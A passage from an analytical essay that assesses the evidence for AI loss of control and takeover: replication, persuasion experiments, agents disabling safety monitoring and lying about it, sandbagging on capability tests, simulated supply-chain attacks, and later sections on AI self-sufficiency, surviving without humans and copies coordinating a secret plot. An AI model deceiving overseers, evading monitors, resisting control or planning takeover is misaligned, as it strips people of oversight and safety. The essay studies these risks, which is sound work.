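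An AI acting on its own initiative would face further barriers. A leading model would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems or recreate them, and it might need large amounts of specialised hardware to run. Renting the hardware would also be difficult. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass cloud computing providers' identity checks. Air and colleagues expect some of these barriers to fall as small models improve.

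The agents in these experiments copied an AI because the researchers told them to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. An AI that gained influence from inside its developer's data centre, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, might never need to replicate without permission.

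### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, a conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

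| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in these comparisons had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

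The AI seems to have won by providing more information. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. These experiments are therefore little evidence of theory of mind, which is a separate capability on the list of seven. The AI would still have a practical advantage outside the laboratory, where it has no reason to limit itself to human speed or length.

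The AI could also get people to act, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This only partly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because few donors would say that giving to a children's charity was against their interests.

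Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla got a very different result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

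Given the 21-point shift, a general inability to persuade can't explain the weak covert effect. The most likely explanation is that people heard fewer arguments from the covert chatbot. Hackenburg's participants spent the whole conversation on one policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. That fits the finding that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. People using a chatbot for something else may also have paid less attention to its political remarks, and other things could have influenced their views during the eight weeks.

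A misaligned AI that wanted to hide its aims would face some of the same difficulty as the covert chatbot. It could still argue openly for things that would help it, such as more autonomy or a larger budget, without revealing why it wanted them. The people it most needed to convince would be engineers, managers and officials, who know their subject and can ask colleagues for advice. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Neither team tested whether an AI could persuade people to give up control of something they were responsible for protecting.

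### Doing paid work

Karnofsky's argument from numbers requires AIs that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer. The most direct test of this is *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real, paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

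That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months. At this rate the remaining gap could close soon, although the last projects may be the hardest. The best model still falls short on most of the projects. If a plan needed three such projects in a row and the AI had one try at each, the AI would complete all three about 7% of the time, assuming the failures were independent. An AI that could recognise its own bad work and start again would do better.

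GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, scored about 21% on the same index, so it can match a professional on only about a fifth of ordinary freelance projects. A takeover would probably require competence at many kinds of work, so the AI's weakest necessary skill could delay it, unless people did that work for the AI.

A freelance project also comes with a client, a description of the task and a clear end. An AI trying to gain power would have to decide for itself what was worth doing and keep going for months or years as circumstances changed. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer ones and lost track of their progress. They also reported that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The five-hour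 attacks on Zero Energy show that some models can now stay on course for much longer, although the two times are not directly comparable, because the half-hour is how long the task takes a person and the five hours is how long the AI took. Both are far shorter than the campaign in AI 2027, in which the AIs work towards control for more than two years.

### Deceiving overseers and recognising tests

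The evidence on deception comes mainly from staged situations. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Evaluators have also found models writing in their reasoning, before giving an answer, that the task might be a test.

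Later models can deceive in more elaborate ways. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, whose code other programmers reuse. No real systems were involved. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can deceive in this way, but what it implies about the model's inclinations depends on the instructions the model had.

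Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine several warning signs into one number. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive ($M$), harm-enabling capability ($C$) and evasion of monitoring ($E$), and then multiplied the scores:

$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

LoC stands for loss of control. Unlike Sienicki and Sienicki, Huang and colleagues multiply their three factors, because they think the risk is high only when all of them are present.

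The models then went through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful objective. The agent failed the test if it achieved the objective and an AI monitor, reviewing the record afterwards, did not notice. Models with higher capability scores tended to fail more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

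The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation across individual models and scenarios was weaker, at 0.57. The researchers also built the simulated cases from the same motives, capabilities and forms of evasion they had used in the score, so some agreement was to be expected. The score may well help to compare models, but nobody knows what value would indicate a danger of real loss of control.

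### Acting without permission outside the laboratory

Incidents that happened during a company's own work are less open to the objection, which can fairly be made against staged tests, that researchers invited the bad behaviour. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

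ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI's agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

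These cases show that agents sometimes evade oversight and make false statements about it in situations that no researcher arranged. They don't show how often this happens, because 19 cases could come from thousands of agent runs or from many millions. The count also leaves out cases nobody noticed, so we can't infer much from it about how well an agent could hide. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an agent was trying to gain lasting power.

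An agent could be dangerous without that ambition, but its opportunities would depend on where people had deployed it. Bengio and colleagues say three features of an AI's position matter most: how important the systems around it are, what channels it can act through, and what its operators have authorised it to do. Tests of a model cannot measure any of these, because people decide them later.

### How good the evidence is

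*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic review of such evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that, according to the theoretical literature, contribute to loss of control. Most of the eight overlap with the list of seven. The additions include reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and goal misgeneralisation, which is learning an unintended goal that worked as well as the intended one in training.

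Some of the studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three of the researchers independently rated each assessment on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote.

- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
- **Content validity:** does it cover all the important aspects of the property?
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

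Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the result "speculative". If most ratings were "reasonable", the result was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the study had found the property. If most were "proceed with caution", it was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the results for each property and checked what stricter or more lenient raters might have concluded.

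| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
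| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. A badly designed study could get a low rating whether the event it examined was almost certain or almost impossible. The researchers also did not calculate how the eight properties would work together, because nobody has a tested model of that.

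The most common weakness was external validity, and no study was rated "reasonable" on it. Several experiments gave a model an explicit goal and then put it in an artificial crisis where only harmful behaviour would achieve it. The model may have been trying to preserve itself, but it may also have been playing a role or following its instructions too literally. Most of the six assessments that found strategic deception share this problem, so together they are weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

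Situational awareness is the only property on which raters reach opposite verdicts. Uuk and colleagues gave the most weight to a study with unusually sound methods, in which models failed tests of situational awareness. They discounted some positive results because a model that recognises a published test may only be remembering it from training. But Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to show situational awareness reliably. How a model recognises a test may not matter much to evaluators, since a model that behaves better whenever it does so will mislead them either way. It would matter in a takeover, because the AI would have to understand situations that nobody had written about.

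The review covers only studies found by August 2025 and systems available by the middle of that year. It therefore leaves out all the tests of the Astra models, Air's replication experiments and Hackenburg's work on persuasion, which came later. The newer evidence could considerably affect the verdict on replication. Uuk and colleagues had one study in favour and one against, which they treated as a draw. The study against had tested the steps separately, but Air and colleagues have since combined breaking in and copying in one continuous run. If raters judged their result at least "weakly plausible", there would be two studies in favour and one against. But the new experiment also used artificial targets, so raters would probably still be cautious about its external validity.

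The selection of studies may also have made the evidence look stronger than it was. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and experiments in which an AI schemes get more attention than those in which it doesn't. Even so, no property reached "highly plausible". They recommend investing in better tests and incident reporting, which seems right whether the true risk is high or low.

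### Requirements nobody has tested

There is now direct evidence that AI systems can break into some well-secured networks when nobody is defending them, copy an AI onto easy targets, out-argue experts by text and do a growing share of freelance work. Some have also interfered with monitoring without anyone intending them to. Researchers have mostly measured these abilities separately, often in different models. Uuk and colleagues point out that the abilities could reinforce each other. They could also undermine each other, as when a series of break-ins draws the attention of the people an AI is trying to reassure.

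No experiment has shown an AI keeping money, machines or authority while competent people tried to take them back, or hiding a hostile plan for months while developers examined and retrained it. Among the four requirements that RAND set out for human extinction, persuasion has the best experimental support, but the same requirement includes keeping the whole effort secret for long enough, which has no comparable evidence. The tests also leave open whether AI systems could keep running without human labour, and whether large numbers of them would cooperate against people.

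Some of these gaps will be hard to close. Huang and colleagues observe that researchers can see a real loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. Uuk and colleagues add that realistically testing the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible. For example, researchers cannot let an AI try to seize a real government to find out whether it would succeed, although they can let it attack a simulated network.

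## Whether AI systems could keep running without human labour

Every AI system runs on machines that people power, repair and replace. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on them would soon stop running too, and the three views differ over how long that dependence will last. If superintelligence is enough for a takeover, it could presumably also invent a way to do without people. If an AI instead took over through numbers, its hundreds of millions of copies could do a great deal of office work, but they would need robots or people to mend a cable. Sceptics see the dependence as a serious obstacle, and RAND listed the ability to carry on without human support as the last of its four requirements for human extinction.

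### The self-destruction argument

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. In a 2023 reply, the research group AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running. Power stations need staff, and somebody has to make and fit replacements when parts of the electricity grid break. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key firms at each step, scattered around the world. Engineers learn much of the necessary skill from one another and never write it down.

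A very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it could not be confident of this until it had tried, and practising would risk detection. People may find it very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but they could much more easily tell whether it is making chips or running its own power grid. The AI could instead persuade or force the experts to work for it until it had learned their skills, but it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is harder to achieve than getting help from a few people it had chosen.

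The argument applies only to an AI that has a reason to survive, such as a long-term goal. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. Still, some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do something similar, or wrongly believe that it could manage without people. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a careful AI would not kill everyone before it could run without human labour, but it does not rule this out.

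### Rebuilding from scavenged hardware

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so missed obvious partial solutions. One thought experiment approaches the problem that way. Everyone has died, and an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, build more robots from spare parts, and repair one another. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. The copies would need a long time to become able to make their own chips, but they might have decades, since solar panels can last thirty years and processors may last much longer than usual if the AI looks after them.

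The AI could also manage with a far simpler chip industry than ours. Competition has made chips cheap, but it has also made the industry enormously complex. An AI with no competitors could use simpler methods, even if they were slow and wasteful.

One objection is that the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks without human workers, which would stop the data centres. An AI with its own solar panels could keep running and might be able to rebuild, even if slowly. It is much less certain that the first AI capable of this would run on a single chip. If it needed a data centre, the grid failure would probably shut it down permanently.

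The robots would also have to multiply before their chips wore out. Growing from two robots to a million, an arbitrary target, takes about nineteen doublings. The robots would have to double in number about every four months if the chips lasted six years, or about every nineteen months if the chips lasted thirty. Unused spare chips would give them longer. The slower pace looks far more achievable, but nobody has shown that robots can build robots from scrap at either pace.

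So an AI that killed everyone might survive, but its survival would depend on a plan it had never tested. If it could wait, it would do better to let people build more robots first.

### What self-sufficiency would require

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a more exact milestone, self-sufficient AI. This is a set of AI systems, together with the machines that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Reaching this milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. AIs might be capable of running power stations through robots, but if people were still doing the work and there were few robots, the AIs might be unable to keep running after the people died.

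The AIs' most urgent need would be electricity, because their chips would stop without it. They would have to run power stations and transmission lines from the first day. They would also have to keep repairing buildings, cables, cooling systems and other equipment, including the repair robots. Even then, they could keep running only until their chips wore out.

To replace the chips, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz and other raw materials, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and etch circuits onto the wafers with some of the most intricate machines in existence. The factories that make those machines have their own suppliers, as do the factories that make motors, batteries and sensors for robots, so it is hard to say where the AI industry ends and the rest of the economy begins. More efficient software could let more copies of the AIs run on the old chips for a while, but Cotra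 expects those gains to run out eventually.

Growing indefinitely would be harder still. The AIs would have to find new sources of energy and materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare events such as severe solar storms. Cotra thinks this would take scientific discoveries well beyond what humans know.

A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the automation of any industry into three stages. At adequacy, machines can produce something without people, however slowly. At parity, losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. In AI production, the machines would become barely self-sufficient soon after adequacy, once they could replace things faster than they wore out. People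 could easily miss that moment, because they wouldn't hand a whole industry over to machines that could barely run it.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

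Lee and Cotra disagree first about robot hands. Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing bodies much more useful.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives evidence for Cotra's side. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. A clumsy hand under skilled control can evidently do a lot. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. But self-sufficiency requires robots to do every necessary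 task, including those that need a good hand.

Lee's second concern is durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. A population of robots that often broke down could still keep going if it had spare parts and each repair took less robot labour than the repaired machine then supplied. But frequent breakdowns would greatly increase the number of robots required.

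Third, Lee expects that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots will take ten to twenty years. Six years before the debate, he visited a company called Starship and thought its delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate from the production of good robots if it were doubling every year, as people do with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs follow predictable trends once production takes off, but not that reliability does.

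The fourth is tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AIs to do this work, because expanding chip production is so profitable, and that more general AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

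Profit is a good reason to expect companies to automate most of the work, but a weaker reason to expect them to automate all of it. Lee predicts that specialised machines will do 95 to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest, which may be too varied or too rare to be worth automating. Cotra responds that general-purpose robots could do the rest, since a robot that can learn any task doesn't need a separate business case for each one. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether robots will become general in the way that language models did.

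Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might bypass humanoid robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Part of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from an older dispute about how quickly a very intelligent AI could invent new technology.

### Robots in 2026

Both say they would change their minds if robots improved faster or more slowly than they expect. Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. Other counts for the first half differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than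 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports 19,100, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

Few of these robots do industrial work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots combined.

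Humanoid robots are also still unreliable. The Californian company Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tasks such as making beds and folding towels. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test of dexterity. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that people still work faster than humanoids in car factories.

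All this fits Lee's view of what robots can do now. But Figure's result also gives Cotra some support, because a model the company trained without its data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9% of trials. If the bodies were the same, better training alone made the robots six times as successful.

The Japanese company FANUC has used specialised robots to assemble other robots in an unstaffed factory since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). Assembly is only one step in a long production chain, though, and twenty-five years later the rest of the chain still depends on people.

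TechNode's article gives forecasts of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) has a similar figure for 2030. If these are yearly shipments, they imply growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the total number of humanoids ever built would pass 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures, in about 2039. If production doubled every year instead, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, around the end of Cotra's ten years.

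In the second case, production would have to rise a thousandfold in a decade. Most of the robots would then be new, so durability would matter less than one might expect. More than 90 million would be working at the end of 2036 if each lasted two years, and about a million if each lasted only a week. The calculation doesn't show that any of the robots would be good enough to run a mine or a chip factory.

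### Industry that makes its own workers

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect growth to speed up once robots can make robots. Today a country that keeps building factories eventually runs out of people to staff them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, industry could manufacture its own workers, which could then build more factories, power stations and chips. The paper calls this growth an industrial explosion.

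MacAskill and Moorhouse see two main barriers: controlling the robots and making them cheaply. They expect better AI to remove the first. For the second, they use the history of solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total installed capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in production would make them 97.5% cheaper. This may be optimistic, since robots, unlike solar panels, have many moving parts.

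Binder estimates the speed of growth from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. The tables show roughly how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of them, so they can be used to estimate how fast the whole system could expand if it never ran short of workers.

| Source | Assumptions | Time for output or robots to double |
|---|---|---|
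| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Factories take two years to build, and three quarters of them make more factories | About 2.5 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A $100,000 robot replaces a $50,000-a-year worker for five times the hours, and owners reinvest all the returns | Under 6 months |
| Binder | Industry uses the methods of 2017 and reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
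| Binder | Industry reinvests only half its output | 20 months |

These figures all describe an economy in which machines can already do the work, so they don't resolve Lee's doubts about whether and when machines will be able to. The start would also be slower. Binder expects that electricity generation would take about four years to double even if human-level AI arrived today, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people, directed by AI, to build the first capable robots.

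This incentive weakens one part of the self-destruction argument. AI Impacts assumed that people would notice an AI learning to make chips or run a power grid. They surely would, but in a boom of this kind they would also be paying for it to learn, so a misaligned AI might not need to build anything in secret. Binder thinks stopping the boom would be very hard, because any country that allowed it would become vastly richer than those that didn't.

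### How many people an AI would need

AIs may be able to manage with fewer or less skilled people before they can do without people entirely. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, at which AIs direct workers who wear cameras and earpieces and need no expertise of their own. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. *The industrial explosion* also expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous factories, because it requires only better thinking by AI. The paper argues that this kind of labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

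Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks millions of robots might one day reduce the number to thousands. Lee disagrees, because the remaining jobs are widely scattered. If AI production depends on a mine in Chile and a robot can do 99% of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. People also climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to fix cables. He isn't sure of the number of people needed, but thinks it might be in the millions or even the hundreds of millions.

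Neither of them has counted, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole system. If AI depends on roughly 30 million people now, automating 95% of their work would leave 1.5 million, and automating 99% would leave 300,000. Reaching Cotra's lower figure of 3,000 would require automating 99.99%.

Automating the last few per cent of tasks matters much less for economic growth than for self-sufficiency. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But the larger economy would depend on as many people as the smaller one did. An economy could therefore go through most of an industrial explosion without becoming self-sufficient.

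The number of people an AI would need to keep running affects what kind of takeover is possible. Cotra observes that an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people could rely on a small group of defectors or captives, while one that needs millions would have to govern something like a country.

### A model of mutual dependence

Dependence might also protect people even if an AI doesn't think about its own survival. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat AI systems as a population under natural selection, in which the kinds that leave more copies become more common. In each cycle of training and deployment, every copy either provides a service to people at some disadvantage to itself, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources to multiply.

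Now and then a failure hits all the copies that share the same software or infrastructure, and people prefer to repair the ones that have been useful to them. Aligned behaviour is then a kind of insurance. It slows a family of AIs down in normal times, but helps it to recover from failures. If people provide only repairs and no other rewards, natural selection favours the following share of aligned behaviour:

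$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

- $f_A^*$ is the share of copies that behave in an aligned way. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.
- $p$ is the probability of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- $c$ is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by being aligned.
- $s$ is the probability that people repair an aligned copy after a failure. They repair other copies with probability $1-s$, and the formula requires $s$ to be above one half.
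- $r$ is the difference between those two probabilities, $2s-1$.
- $h_H$ is the number of copies that human repair adds to the next cycle for each copy repaired.
- $h_A$ is the number that each copy contributes after a failure without any human help.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the repairs people make to the wrong AIs, and the third subtracts the AIs' ability to repair themselves. The table uses a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, which Lo and Zhao chose for illustration.

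| Accuracy of human repair ($s$) | Self-repair relative to human repair ($h_A/h_H$) | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 80% | 0 | 0% |

With these values, aligned behaviour disappears once AIs can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can, which is long before they are self-sufficient. This happens however carefully people choose which AIs to help.

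A second equation describes what happens to people:

$$I_H = \gamma_H + \Lambda(\nu)\,\big[f_A\beta_+ - (1-f_A)\beta_-\big]$$

$I_H$ is the growth rate of the human population, $\gamma_H$ is what that rate would be without AI, and $\nu$ is the number of AI copies per person. $\Lambda(\nu)$ is AI's influence on population growth, which starts at zero and rises with $\nu$. $f_A$ is the actual aligned share, while $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ measure the good done by aligned behaviour and the harm done by other behaviour. If AI's influence could rise without limit, a 20% aligned share would keep the population growing only if $\beta_+$ were more than four times $\beta_-$.

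Suppose first that AIs cannot repair themselves, so $h_A$ is zero. If AIs harm people and the human population shrinks, fewer people are left to repair the AIs. Each failure then destroys more of the AIs, their influence falls, and the human population can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, the human population does not dwindle to nothing in this case.

If AIs can repair themselves well enough to outgrow humanity unaided, this protection disappears. The AI population can keep growing while the human population declines, and as people lose the capacity to make repairs, natural selection favours helping them even less. The outcome can depend on when failures happen, which is a matter of luck. In 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, the aligned share of AIs rose high enough to secure human growth within ten human generations.

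AIs' dependence on people can also decline without anyone intending it. Each unit of resources that AIs spend on aligned behaviour yields $r h_H/c$ units of extra repair. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, selection eliminates aligned behaviour completely. If people can make only a fixed number of repairs, each AI copy receives fewer as the population grows, which has much the same effect as better self-repair.

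The proof is less reassuring than it sounds. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, so it could fall below one person without ever reaching zero. The model also covers only gradual growth and decline, not a sudden attack on everyone. Lo and Zhao say that their parameters are difficult to estimate and that the thresholds are not forecasts. The AIs in their model also don't plan, whereas an AI that plans could behave well only for as long as it needed humans to repair it.

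Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, considers an AI that does plan. Conflict would seriously harm the AI while it depended on human industry, so it might do better to cooperate and gradually build its own industry in space. It could then escape human control without defeating anyone. Potapov doesn't claim that such an AI would be benevolent, and thinks the project could take decades or even a century. If he is right, people would have time while the AI still depended on them, but the AI would be using that time to become independent.

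### Ruling people without replacing them

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could rule people without its own robotic infrastructure, which it would need only to rule a world without them. Cotra also thinks AIs could plausibly keep firm control while people still did key physical work. Every human dictator has depended on other people's labour.

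Still, people who do essential work have some power over whoever needs it. A takeover in the strict sense has to last, so an AI that depended on millions of workers would have to prevent mass strikes, perhaps for decades. It might pay the workers well, watch them closely or keep them from realising who was in charge. These methods require persuasion and authority more than robotics.

If AI systems could keep running without human labour, workers would lose their power over them. Binder makes a similar point about human governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could let every government do the same.

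A takeover might therefore be possible much earlier than the self-sufficient AI that Cotra and Lee forecast. Cotra says developers certainly shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would try to become less dependent on people, and that people could watch for signs of this.

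## Whether AI systems would have to coordinate

A takeover by large numbers of AIs could fail if the AIs worked against each other. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that hundreds of millions of copies would side with one another against humans. The strategy he describes, in which AIs wait for an opportunity, could fail if one AI acted too early and alarmed people. A superintelligence would face the same problem if it ran that many copies. The severity of the problem depends on whether the AIs are copies of one model, come from rival companies, or have no aim in common.

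### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have identical weights, so they tend to reason alike. If one copy would join a plot in a certain situation, another copy in the same situation probably would too. Human plotters can't count on this, because anyone they approach might report them, and the risk grows with every recruit.

The table gives the probability that a plot stays secret if it needs ten AIs and any one of them might report it. The chances of reporting are made up.

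| Chance that a given AI reports the plot | Ten AIs that decide independently | Ten copies that always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 60% | 95% |
| 20% | 11% | 80% |

Real copies would fall somewhere between the last two columns, because they have different instructions and see different information.

AI systems with a common origin don't necessarily share goals, because a goal may refer to the system that has it. Two copies that want more theorems proved, no matter by whom, can work together without conflict. But if each copy wants to finish its own task, they will come into conflict when those tasks are incompatible.

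Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, but didn't tell them at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents concluded that their rivals were deliberately interfering and started shutting down each other's processes. The instructions were bound to cause some conflict, but having the same developer evidently didn't make the agents trust each other.

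### Cooperation in the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence that AIs can also cooperate on a large scale without being asked comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating it and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

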